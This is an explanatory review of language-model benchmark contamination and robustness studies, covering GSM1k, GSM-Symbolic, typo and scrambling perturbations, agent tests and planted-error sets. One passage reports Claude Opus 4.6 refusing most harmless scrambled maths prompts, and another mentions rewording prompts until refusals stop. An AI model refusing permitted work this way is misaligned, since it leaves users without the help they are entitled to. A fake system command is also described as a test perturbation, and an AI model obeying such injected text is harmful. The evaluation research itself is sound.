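The cleanest way to make two matching tests is to write all the items at once, split them at random, and keep one half secret for several years. The halves would then differ in difficulty only by chance, and standard formulas give the expected size of that difference. Recht and colleagues knew of no secret half for ImageNet or CIFAR-10, and GSM8K's makers published their whole test set.

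### Which models lost points

Scale AI ran 63 models on both sets. The largest drop was 8 points, for Yi-6B-Chat, and some families of models lost points at almost every size, notably Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models. The leading models of 2024 lost little or nothing. The table gives some of the results from *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. A negative drop means that the model did better on the new problems. The last column gives the drop with a prompt that had different worked examples and a different answer format.

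| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop, other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 75.0% | 0.9 | −1.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
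| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

A slightly harder test could produce some of this pattern without any contamination, because middling models lose more points than strong ones when questions get harder. But the added difficulty should affect models of the same ability about equally. Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo were less than a point apart on GSM8K, but about six points apart on GSM1k. That comparison is better evidence of inflated scores than any single model's drop, since it doesn't depend on the two tests being equally hard.

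Inflated scores also changed how some models ranked. Math-Shepherd, a small model trained specifically for mathematics, beat Claude 3 Opus by 2.4 points on GSM8K but lost to it by 7 points on GSM1k.

The results for individual models are less stable than the overall pattern. By the paper's test statistics, 17 of the 63 models had a statistically significant drop at the 5% level with one prompt and 12 did with the other, but only five did with both. Chance alone would produce about two such drops per prompt, so some of them must be real, but a drop with one prompt is weak evidence that a particular model is contaminated. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, lost half a point with one prompt and a statistically significant 3.5 points with the other.

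In May 2024, the first version of *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* reported drops of up to 13 points on 1,250 items. For the later version, Scale AI reduced the set to 1,205 items and raised the limit on answer length, which had cut some models off before they finished their working. The largest drop in that version was 8 points.

### Memorization and other causes

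Scale AI looked for signs of memorization by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test items. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has seen in training. Models that assigned the items higher probabilities also tended to lose more points on GSM1k, with a rank correlation of 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper's abstract calls 0.36 a squared correlation, which would make the relationship stronger, but the body of the paper and a second measure, a Kendall's τ of 0.29, are more consistent with 0.36 being the correlation itself.

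Some models do not fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops in score but assigned GSM8K's text a relatively low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded each step of a solution, and Scale AI suspects that this grading passed on the correct reasoning for GSM8K problems without the problems appearing in the training data. The Llemma models assigned the text a high probability, and their developers had found a few GSM8K items in the training data, but their scores barely dropped.

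Developers can also inflate a score without leaking any items. They may collect training problems that resemble the benchmark, or save several versions of a model during training and release the one that does best on it. A matched test picks up these effects along with contamination, so a drop alone does not show that the test leaked. Even the models with the largest drops could solve many new problems; Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved half of GSM1k.

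### Why the leading models lost so little

Scale AI offers two explanations for the leading models' results. Their developers may have kept test items out of the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. The company leans toward the second because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have taken such care with only its largest model.

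Simple arithmetic supports the idea that ability can hide contamination. Suppose a model would solve a share p of unseen problems and has memorized the answers to a share f of the benchmark at random. Memorization helps only on problems the model would otherwise fail, so its score rises by:

f × (1 − p)

Llama 3 8B Instruct solved 69.0% of GSM1k and scored 6.2 points higher on GSM8K. Memorizing 20% of GSM8K would produce that gap. Llama 3 70B Instruct solved 90.0% of GSM1k, so memorizing the same 20% would have raised its GSM8K score by only 2 points. Its observed gap was 1.4 points, with a margin of error of about 2.2. The two models' results are therefore consistent with equal contamination.

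The result is similar for Mistral's models. Mistral Medium's 3.5-point drop corresponds to memorizing about 14% of GSM8K. Memorizing the same share would have raised Mistral Large's score by 2.1 points, which is less than the margin of error of nearly 3 points on its result. So the absence of a drop is not evidence that Mistral Large's training data was clean. It also doesn't rule out careful filtering by other developers. Whether test questions leaked into the training data matters less to someone who only wants to know how good a strong model is at grade-school arithmetic, because a leak could hardly have raised its score by more than a few points.

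### What happened to GSM1k

Scale AI at first kept GSM1k private to prevent contamination. It promised to release the set once three open-source models of different lineages reached 95%, or by the end of 2025, a date it later changed to June 2025. It kept the promise, and the set was public as *gsm1k* on the model- and data-sharing site Hugging Face by February 2026, with files dating from around March 2025.

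Later models soon scored close to 100% on GSM1k. On Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, which the company retired in January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.6% and Llama 3.1 405B Instruct scored 95.6%. Scores on GSM8K are also near the maximum. *SEAL* (2026) reports 97.3% for GPT-5 and 97.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, which leaves little room for a gap between the two tests even if both models had seen every item. A new comparison would also be hard to interpret because developers can now train on GSM1k too.

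Claude 3 Opus's score on GSM1k rose from 82.4% in the paper to 95.2% on the leaderboard, where people read the answers. For the paper, a program had extracted the last number in each answer, which penalized models that gave the right answer in an unexpected format. The 12.8-point gain is larger than any drop in the original study, so the program had probably hidden more of Claude 3 Opus's ability than memorization added to any model's score. The same program graded the old and new tests, so its mistakes largely cancel out in the difference between a model's two scores, but not in a comparison between Claude 3 Opus and a model that follows the expected format.

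### Questions dated after training

Evaluators can use questions that other people publish on known dates instead of writing a matched test. A model cannot have memorized a question that appeared after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends.

*LiveCodeBench* (2024) applies this idea to programming. It collects problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records when each appeared. The 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek base model solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September, the month of its release. Mistral's programming model, Codestral, solved 36.5% of problems from May 2023 to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones. GPT-4o's performance also fell on problems published after its training cutoff.

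*MathArena* (2025) does the same with mathematics competitions. It tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven contests held in 2025 and concluded that contamination had affected earlier benchmarks. However, each contest has only about 23 problems on average, and a score of 80% on 23 problems has a margin of error of about 16 points.

Benchmarks that rely on question dates also become outdated as models train on newer data. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language models to act as agents, uses LiveCodeBench's sixth release, which has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. GPT-5.5's training data ends in December 2025, so it may have seen any of those problems. Evaluators have to keep adding problems and report which dates they used, so two models tested a year apart will have faced different questions.

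The main weakness of before-and-after comparisons is that newer questions may be harder. Contest organizers do not have to keep difficulty constant from month to month, so harder problems may account for part of Codestral's 8-point drop. A gradual change in difficulty is unlikely to explain a fall as steep as DeepSeek's, from 60% to almost nothing.

A second model can help separate the effect of contamination from that of harder problems. Suppose model A's training data ends in June, and it solves 60% of the spring's problems and 45% of the autumn's. Model B's training data ends after both sets were published, and it solves 70% and 62%. B scores 8 points lower on the autumn problems, presumably because they are harder. If the added difficulty lowers A's score by the same amount, contamination accounts for the other 7 points of A's 15-point drop. That assumption is doubtful if one model is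 much stronger than the other.

Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. They tested five recent models on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events such as elections, using only events that took place after the models' cutoffs. No model could have known the outcomes, but four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions. This is probably because models know more about the world just before their cutoff than about the world a year later, and this knowledge helps them forecast without having seen the outcomes. An auditor would have taken the difference in scores for contamination.

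They also prove that the size of a leak cannot be calculated from before-and-after scores alone. They measure error as the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If a model's average error on questions from before its cutoff is 0.15, its error without leaked information could have been anywhere from 0.15 to 1. The leak could therefore have reduced the error by anywhere from 0 to 0.85, and more questions would not narrow that range.

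They look for a sudden jump at the cutoff itself. Problem difficulty and genuine knowledge should change gradually over time, whereas memorization stops where the training data ends. Zhang and Stadie applied this method to LiveCodeBench, using models with 2025 cutoffs for comparison. GPT-4o's advantage on older problems jumped by 9.0 points at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's jumped by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model showed a significant jump at any other date tested. Such a jump is much stronger evidence of contamination than a falling score, although the method measures the effect only for problems published near the cutoff.

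For newer models, the evidence comes from forecasting. Zhang and Stadie compared DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with two models whose training data ended in January 2026, and found no significant jump in advantage at the four models' cutoffs. When they instead compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that older GPT-5 models had made before the events, its advantage jumped by 0.078 on their error scale, but that result rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff. The first comparisons could not detect effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11, so they do not rule out leaked information.

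The choice of comparison model also matters. Zhang and Stadie found no significant inflation for the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B when they compared it with GPT-5, chosen because its accuracy changed over time in a similar way. When they used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, the estimated inflation rose to 0.055. Matching two models therefore has some of the same problems as matching two tests. Editing the names and numbers in an old question, as in GSM-Symbolic, avoids some of these problems by keeping the solution steps the same.

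## The same questions with names, numbers or wording changed

A program can produce thousands of variants from a few existing questions by changing the names, numbers or wording, which takes much less work than writing new problems like those in GSM1k. But these changes can also make a question harder or less clear, which may explain some of the best-known results.

### Turning a problem into a template

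Most large sets of variants come from templates, which are word problems with blanks and rules for filling them. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) shows how a template was made from a GSM8K problem about toys. A child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys, and the question is how many balls were in the tube. The answer is 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14.

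An annotator marks the names and numbers that can change, then gives each name a list of substitutes and each number a range. In the published template, there can be 5 to 100 each of blocks, animals and rings, 85 to 200 balls, and 100 to 500 toys in total. The annotator also writes conditions that keep the problem consistent, here that the four kinds of toy add up to the total. A program then draws values that meet the conditions, for example 40 blocks, 25 animals, 15 rings and a total of 170, which makes the answer 90 balls.

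Many problems also need a divisibility condition so that the answer is a whole number. If Natalia sells clips to x friends in April and half as many in May, x has to be even. Such conditions rule out many combinations of values, so Mirzadeh and colleagues widened some ranges to get enough variants.

A program checked each template to confirm that no original value was left in the text, that the original values met the template's conditions, and that they produced the original answer. People also read ten random variants of each template. After testing the models, the researchers reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly, since it might be faulty.

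### Apple's results from 2024

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, made templates from 100 GSM8K test problems and used them to generate 50 test sets, each with one variant of every problem. They then ran 25 models on the 100 originals and on all 50 sets.

A model's score could differ considerably from set to set. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart. Of the 25 models, 21 scored unusually high on the original questions compared with the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation. When they changed only the names, the original scores were much closer to the middle of the range of variant scores. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

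They also made the problems longer. In one, a caller pays $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. One added clause cuts the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and another takes 25% off any bill above $10. The call now costs $18, which takes more steps to work out.

The most widely discussed test added an irrelevant clause to math problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

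| Model | Originals | Variants | Two clauses that matter | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

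When an irrelevant clause was added to the problems, Phi-3-mini scored more than 65 points below its result on the full GSM8K test set. Several models did no better after being shown eight solved variants of the same problem, although some weaker models improved markedly. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate solution steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning. Their results give some reason to doubt this, since o1-preview did about as well on problems with two extra clauses as on the ordinary variants.

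### How much of the drop was chance

The 50 sets give a precise average for each model's score on the variants, but there is only one set of originals. The instruction-tuned Gemma2-9B scored 87.0% on the originals and averaged 79.1% on the variants, with a standard error of about 0.4 points across the 50 sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a significance test that treats the original score as exact, which makes the 7.9-point gap look enormous relative to its standard error. But a score of 87% on 100 problems has a standard error of 3.4 points, so the gap is only a little over two standard errors.

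The ICLR Blogposts reanalysis made this objection, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant on its assumptions. They dispute the assumptions, which treat each answer as a random draw with some probability of success. They argue that anyone who understands a problem can solve it whatever the characters are called, so a model that passes the original should pass every renamed version. Gemma2-9B's failure to do so is good evidence of inconsistency, but it does not show that the original scores were inflated, because a model can be equally inconsistent on originals and variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues also write that a grade-school student would not vary this much, but they did not test any students.

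Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models, all open-weight (anyone can download them). They used a form of logistic regression that gives each template its own difficulty, so it compares a model's result on an original problem with its results on variants of that problem. To estimate the uncertainty, they resampled whole templates 2,000 times, because results on the 50 variants of each problem are correlated.

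Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the variants at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 tests. After Długosz and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, only Microsoft's Phi-2 still showed a significant drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%.

Drops in the other 12 models may have gone undetected, because 100 originals are too few to reliably detect a drop of a few points. Even Llama 3 8B Instruct's 7.1-point drop was not significant. Nineteen of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. Because all 20 models were given the same 100 originals, such a one-sided result could arise by chance more easily than if each model had been given different problems. Nearly every model would lose points if those originals happened to be slightly easier than their variants.

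The rerun also casts doubt on some of the 2024 figures. Gemma 7B lost 24.4 points in Apple's results but only 0.3 in the rerun. Długosz and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to changes in the models' published versions and small details of the prompts. Another likely cause is that Apple's table gives one version's results for both models in five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. The models in each pair have exactly the same average and spread on the variants, although Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version differ by 17 points on the originals. Such an error would explain two odd results, Gemma 7B's drop and Llama 3 8B's 13.6-point gain.

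### Larger numbers in the variants

The published template for the problem about toys cannot generate the original, which has 14 balls and 62 toys, because the template requires at least 85 balls and 100 toys. Larger numbers cause more arithmetic mistakes, so a model could choose the right operations and still do worse on the variants.

The ICLR Blogposts reanalysis estimated the size of this effect by measuring how often two small models correctly add numbers of various lengths. Phi-3.5-mini had an estimated 82.1% chance of getting all three operations in the toy problem right with the published ranges, and an 86.6% chance with ranges closer to the original numbers. This 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole benchmark. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. These estimates concern one template, and the other 99 may have had better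 ranges.

Długosz and colleagues therefore compared the numbers in all 100 originals with those in the 5,000 variants. The variants' numbers were clearly larger. The share of numbers below a given size was up to 12 percentage points higher in the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues had noticed more three-digit answers in the variants but thought the change too small to matter, since models rarely make mistakes with numbers of that size. In Gemma2-9B's solutions, 98.9% of the equations were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. But small differences add up over several steps. If mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one error in a four-equation problem rises from 4.3% to 6.6%, which would account for about 2 of the 7.9 points the model lost.

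Długosz and colleagues then added the size of each question's numbers to the regression, measured as the sum of their base-10 logarithms. With this added, four of the eight significant drops were no longer significant.

They also asked the models to write a short Python function for each problem, which left the arithmetic to the computer. Phi-2's score rose from 39.7% to 66.6% on the variants but only from 60.0% to 63.0% on the originals, which eliminated its 20-point drop. Phi-2 could evidently work out which operations the variants needed, so a failure to understand the problems does not explain the drop. Memorization still might explain it, because a model that had seen the originals' worked solutions would make fewer arithmetic mistakes on them.

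The evidence for memorization is stronger for Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B. Number size explained little or none of their drops, and Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except reliance on patterns from training. But the drops were not significant with any of the four other prompt formats, so the original prompt may have caused some of the loss. All 20 models in the rerun have fewer than 30 billion parameters and none is recent, so the results are weak evidence about leading models. The few leading models in Apple's study mostly lost little accuracy when only names and numbers changed.

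### Whether the added clauses are really irrelevant

The drops from added clauses are too large for chance or slightly larger numbers to explain. It is less clear whether the models were wrong to use the extra information. One of Apple's problems asks how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins, if the buyers plan to donate three loaves and two muffins. The donation does not change the cost, so the difference is $60. o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. Some people might do the same, because the wording implies that the donation matters.

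Apple never released its questions with added clauses, so outsiders cannot check how many are ambiguous. A 2026 replication therefore had to use new questions, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote by adding a clause to each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions. Of the new questions, 945 were usable. The replication tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the drops in their scores closely matched those from 2024.

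GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause could reasonably affect the answer, and only 117 of the 945 passed as irrelevant. It kept a remark that four of the boys were siblings of some of the girls, but rejected a clause saying that a review had reclassified three of a basketball player's shots as two-pointers, which could well change his total. On the 117 questions that passed, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

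This is evidence that ambiguity caused most of the drop, but the audit has weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the clauses and passed 36% of them, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%. The two models' agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This disagreement is a minor problem, because the drop vanished with either model's selection. A more serious problem is that language models selected the questions for a test of language models, and they may have kept mainly the clauses that such models easily ignore. Human auditors would avoid this problem. Several people could solve each question independently, and the researchers could discard any question that got different answers.

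### Seven kinds of change to the same 100 problems

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, made a wider range of changes to the same 100 originals. Six kinds of change do not affect the correct answer. They reword the problem, add typing noise, alter the layout, insert irrelevant sentences, add background, or append instructions that conflict with the task. A seventh makes the problem unanswerable, and the model should point this out. Each kind of change has five levels. A language model generated 5,673 candidate versions, and automatic checks rejected 1,200 for faults such as altered quantities or changed meaning.

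The table shows some of the results for four older models. Heavily changed questions count more than lightly changed ones in every row except the first.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Rewording | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Typing noise | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
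| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |
| Unanswerable question | 69.5% | 66.2% | 70.9% | 76.8% |

Irrelevant sentences hardly affected the scores of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but lowered GPT-4o mini's by about 20 points. So some models do have the weakness that Apple reported, though stronger models don't always have it. As in the replication, a language model judged whether the sentences were relevant, but the sentences themselves were different.

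Conflicting instructions, ranging from a mild suggestion to a fake system command to disregard the problem, lowered every model's score. Golsefid counts the original answer as correct in every case. This makes the result harder to interpret, because a user who adds an instruction to a question often wants the model to follow it.

When an unanswerable question was missing information, the models identified the problem 92% to 95% of the time. When it had an impossible premise, three of the four models identified the problem only 7% or 8% of the time and usually calculated a number anyway. The prompt's request for a final numerical answer may have encouraged this, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the models identified missing information under the same prompt.

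### Typing errors

Typing errors can lower scores much more than the table suggests. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one character in 10% of the words in questions from GSM8K and three other benchmarks, either replacing it with a character from a neighboring key or swapping it with the next character. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B's score fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with replacements and to 56.9% with swaps. Adding fillers such as "um" left it at 84.0%, so longer questions alone did not cause the drops.

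Misspellings probably lower accuracy because models read text as tokens, which are common words or parts of words, and a misspelling can break a familiar word into unusual pieces. Zhu and colleagues found that these breaks predicted failure better than question length did, and that restoring the correct tokens recovered all the lost accuracy.

Some of the drop in GSM8K scores occurs simply because the swaps change numbers in the problems. If a swap turns 48 into 84, the question has changed and the stored answer is wrong. A model can then solve the altered problem correctly and still be marked wrong, so a fair test has to leave the numbers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that, among problems models had solved before the swaps, the models failed 77% when an error hit a number and 33% otherwise. Golsefid checked that the important quantities survived the typing noise, and the scores of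 o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash barely fell.

Changed numbers cannot account for every loss, though, because three of the four benchmarks test reading and common sense. GPT-5.4 averaged 90.8% over the four benchmarks and 81.5% with wrong keys. With its reasoning mode on, its score fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on a smaller sample than the open models, so the difference between the two modes is less certain than the loss itself.

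### Scrambled problems and refusals

A test can scramble a problem's text without changing the mathematics. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 reversible changes to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics exam. Some reverse the word order, some interleave two problems, and some write the text up and down the columns of a grid. For all but the simplest change, the prompt explains the rule, and a person could recover the problem with pen and paper. The researchers confirmed that a program could restore every original.

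Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell far more for open-weight models, by an average of 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B. Even strong models had trouble with particular layouts. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns.

A model has to unscramble the text before it can do the mathematics, and the score doesn't show which step failed. Unscrambling also uses up part of the token limit. Golikov and colleagues counted any response that reached about 32,000 tokens as wrong, which may have penalized models that write long solutions. To remove the unscrambling step, they gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open models did worse as more problems came before it, even though the token limit was four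 times as high. Their lower scores on scrambled text may therefore partly reflect difficulty with long reasoning.

Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by an average of 52%, mostly because it refused most of the prompts that involved rearranging symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. Such refusals are a drawback for anyone who needs the model to work with unusual text, but they don't measure its ability to solve AIME problems.

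The benchmark also cannot detect memorized answers. Once a model has unscrambled the text, the problem is the same as the published one, so the model can recall the solution. GPT-5.4's small loss shows that it handles strange formatting well, but memorization could still have inflated its AIME score.

### Agents with missing or false information

Agents are models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as file readers and calendars. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon covers work across many software applications. The researchers removed information, added something irrelevant or introduced an error in one of four places: the user's request, the written procedures, the notes from earlier work or the tool descriptions. This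 made 12 kinds of change. Every agent attempted each task once in its original form and once with each change.

Two models with the same score on the original tasks could do very differently on the changed ones. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on APEX-Agents, but they fell to 54.1 and 36.4. The ranking changed too. DeepSeek-V4-Flash led on the original tasks with 88.0 and came seventh on the changed ones with 47.0. Two of the most capable models in the study lost less than average:

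| Model | APEX-Agents, original | APEX-Agents, changed | Toolathlon, original | Toolathlon, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| Average of ten models | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

The small number of tasks makes the comparisons uncertain. With 25 tasks and one attempt at each, a score of 64% has a margin of error of up to 19 points, so the two models that tied at that score may not have been equally good. Luck on the original tasks also exaggerates the later drop of whichever model ranked first on them, but it could hardly explain all of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 41-point drop.

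These changes test different abilities than renaming a word problem does. When information is missing, the agent has to ask a simulated user for it. When a document is wrong, the agent has to notice the conflict or check another source. Xu and colleagues examined 30 failed attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash at changed versions of 13 tasks that it had completed in their original form. In 27 of them, its written reasoning contained no mention of a possible problem. The most common mistake was to accept a false value and carry it through to the final result. A low score on the changed tasks therefore often reflects a failure to check information. Checking matters in real work, but the original tasks may hardly have required it.

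### Which controls separate the causes

A drop on changed questions can have at least five causes, and different controls rule them out.

| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| Memorized originals | Make the same changes to new problems that the model cannot have seen |
| Weak reasoning | Take over the arithmetic or decoding, and see whether the model now solves the variants |
| Harder variants | Match the size of the numbers and the number of steps, then compare how often people solve each set |
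| Ambiguous wording | Have several people answer independently, and drop questions on which they disagree |
| Refusal | Count refusals separately from wrong answers |

Researchers need four scores to control for memorization. Suppose a model solves 90% of a public benchmark's problems and 80% of their variants. The researchers then write new problems, and the model solves 82% of those and 80% of their variants. Changing the problems lowers the score by 10 points on the public benchmark but only 2 on the new one, so memorization probably accounts for the 8-point difference. If the model had also lost 10 points on the new problems, memorization could not explain the drop.

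The cause would then be harder variants, ambiguous wording or a model that handles changes poorly. Human results can help distinguish these causes. If people also do worse on the variants, the changes probably made the questions harder or less clear. If people do equally well on the originals and the variants, the model is more likely the cause of the drop. Even so, some changes, such as writing the text down the columns of a grid, may be harder for models than for people.

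A score that leaves out refusals measures how well a model does only on the problems it attempts, which may be the easier ones. Rewriting the prompt until the model stops refusing, and then scoring every problem, gives a fairer comparison.

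## Test sets with errors planted in known numbers and kinds

People also use language models to check existing work, such as a manuscript, a clinical note or a calculation. To test this ability, a test builder puts mistakes of known kind and place into correct material and records how many the model finds. This resembles mutation analysis in software testing, in which engineers deliberately introduce faults into a working program to see whether their tests catch them.

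### Why builders plant errors

Errors in edited text are rare. In *CLFEC*, Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial proofreading programs on two million characters of professional Chinese text, mostly from government websites. People checked what the programs flagged and confirmed an average of 4.06 errors per 10,000 characters for each program. At that rate, a test with 1,000 errors would need about 2.5 million characters.

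Most of the errors were wrong words, and the few factual errors were mainly in names, terms and units that a program can look up in a list. Posts from online forums had 13.62 errors per 10,000 characters, but they were informal, and often no authoritative source existed for the correct version.

The figure of 4.06 is too low because it leaves out punctuation and any errors the programs missed. Missed errors are a serious problem for a test, since we can't calculate the share of errors a model found without knowing the total. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) describe a related difficulty with withdrawn scientific papers, where the exact error is often missing from the withdrawal note. A test builder who plants the errors knows how many there are, where they are and what the correct text is.

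### From clean text to a finished test

The builder starts with material that has as few errors as possible, because a model gets no credit for finding a real mistake that the builder overlooked. Xi and colleagues used 623 papers accepted by a leading machine learning conference in 2025. Peer review gave some assurance of quality, and the papers were recent enough that most of the models were unlikely to have trained on them.

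The next step is a taxonomy, or list of error types. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) lists 62 types for experimental psychology, including statistical mistakes and unsupported causal claims. Xi and colleagues thought a fixed list would miss too much, so they had a language model extract each paper's main claims and then alter the text to undermine one of them. This method allows for errors that no list anticipates, but it gives the builder less control over the number of each type.

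Kai and colleagues planted errors to a quota of one language error per 150 characters and at most one factual error per paragraph. The finished set has 48.94 errors per 10,000 characters. That is about 12 times the rate that the proofreading programs found in professional text, though the comparison is inexact because the new figure includes punctuation errors.

Language models usually insert the errors, but Kai and colleagues had people write the grammatical ones because the models' attempts were hard to control. An error may also affect later parts of the document. In *MedPhysBench*, Nusrat (2026) planted mistakes in worksheets for medical physics calculations, such as the radiation dose for a patient. A program changed one step and recalculated all the later ones, as a person who had made that mistake would have done.

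The builder then filters out edits that are not really errors and often those that are too easy to find. Finally, the builder keeps an unaltered copy of each altered item as a control. A model should flag the altered version and accept the unaltered one. Half the items in Nusrat's checking tests are correct and half are faulty, and Kai and colleagues included a separate group of error-free paragraphs. Neither Xi and colleagues, who tested models only on altered papers, nor Litvak measured false alarms.

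### Errors in scientific papers

To build FLAWS, Xi and colleagues had GPT-5 write 9,154 errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro write 4,025. Each model judged which of its own errors were too easy, then searched for the rest in a fresh session. The researchers discarded every error it found. After this filtering, 7% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini's remained. The researchers then dropped files that would not compile and kept one error per paper from each model, which left 713 altered papers. Human reviewers judged 110 of 118 sampled errors to be valid.

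Five leading models of late 2025 read the papers and listed up to ten suspect passages in each, most serious first. An error counted as found if any passage on a model's list matched the altered text or other text the error affected.

| Model | First guess | Within three | Within ten | Typical number of guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
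| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4 or 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 4 |

GPT-5 located 39.1% of the errors within ten guesses, but part of its lead came from making more guesses. Grok 4 did about as well as GPT-5 on the first guess. The test did not penalize wrong guesses, though a human reviewer would have to check each one.

The 39.1% is also a poor estimate of how many errors GPT-5 would find in ordinary papers, because the filters had removed many easy ones. When GPT-5 searched for 1,358 of its own errors during filtering, it found 726, or 53%. The prompt helped by revealing that someone had broken one of the paper's claims. But before that search, GPT-5 had rejected about four-fifths of its errors as too easy. A builder can therefore change the score a lot by filtering more or less strictly.

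Filtering can also affect the ranking, because it removes the errors a model is best at finding. Xi and colleagues accounted for this by leaving out each model's results on its own errors when they estimated overall ability. GPT-5 still came first.

Results on Litvak's test also depended on the builder's choices. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, but the first set was so basic that the models found nearly all of them. Litvak replaced them with subtler errors, some made by deleting text. One paper, for example, is missing the sentence that explains how the researchers calculated their main outcome.

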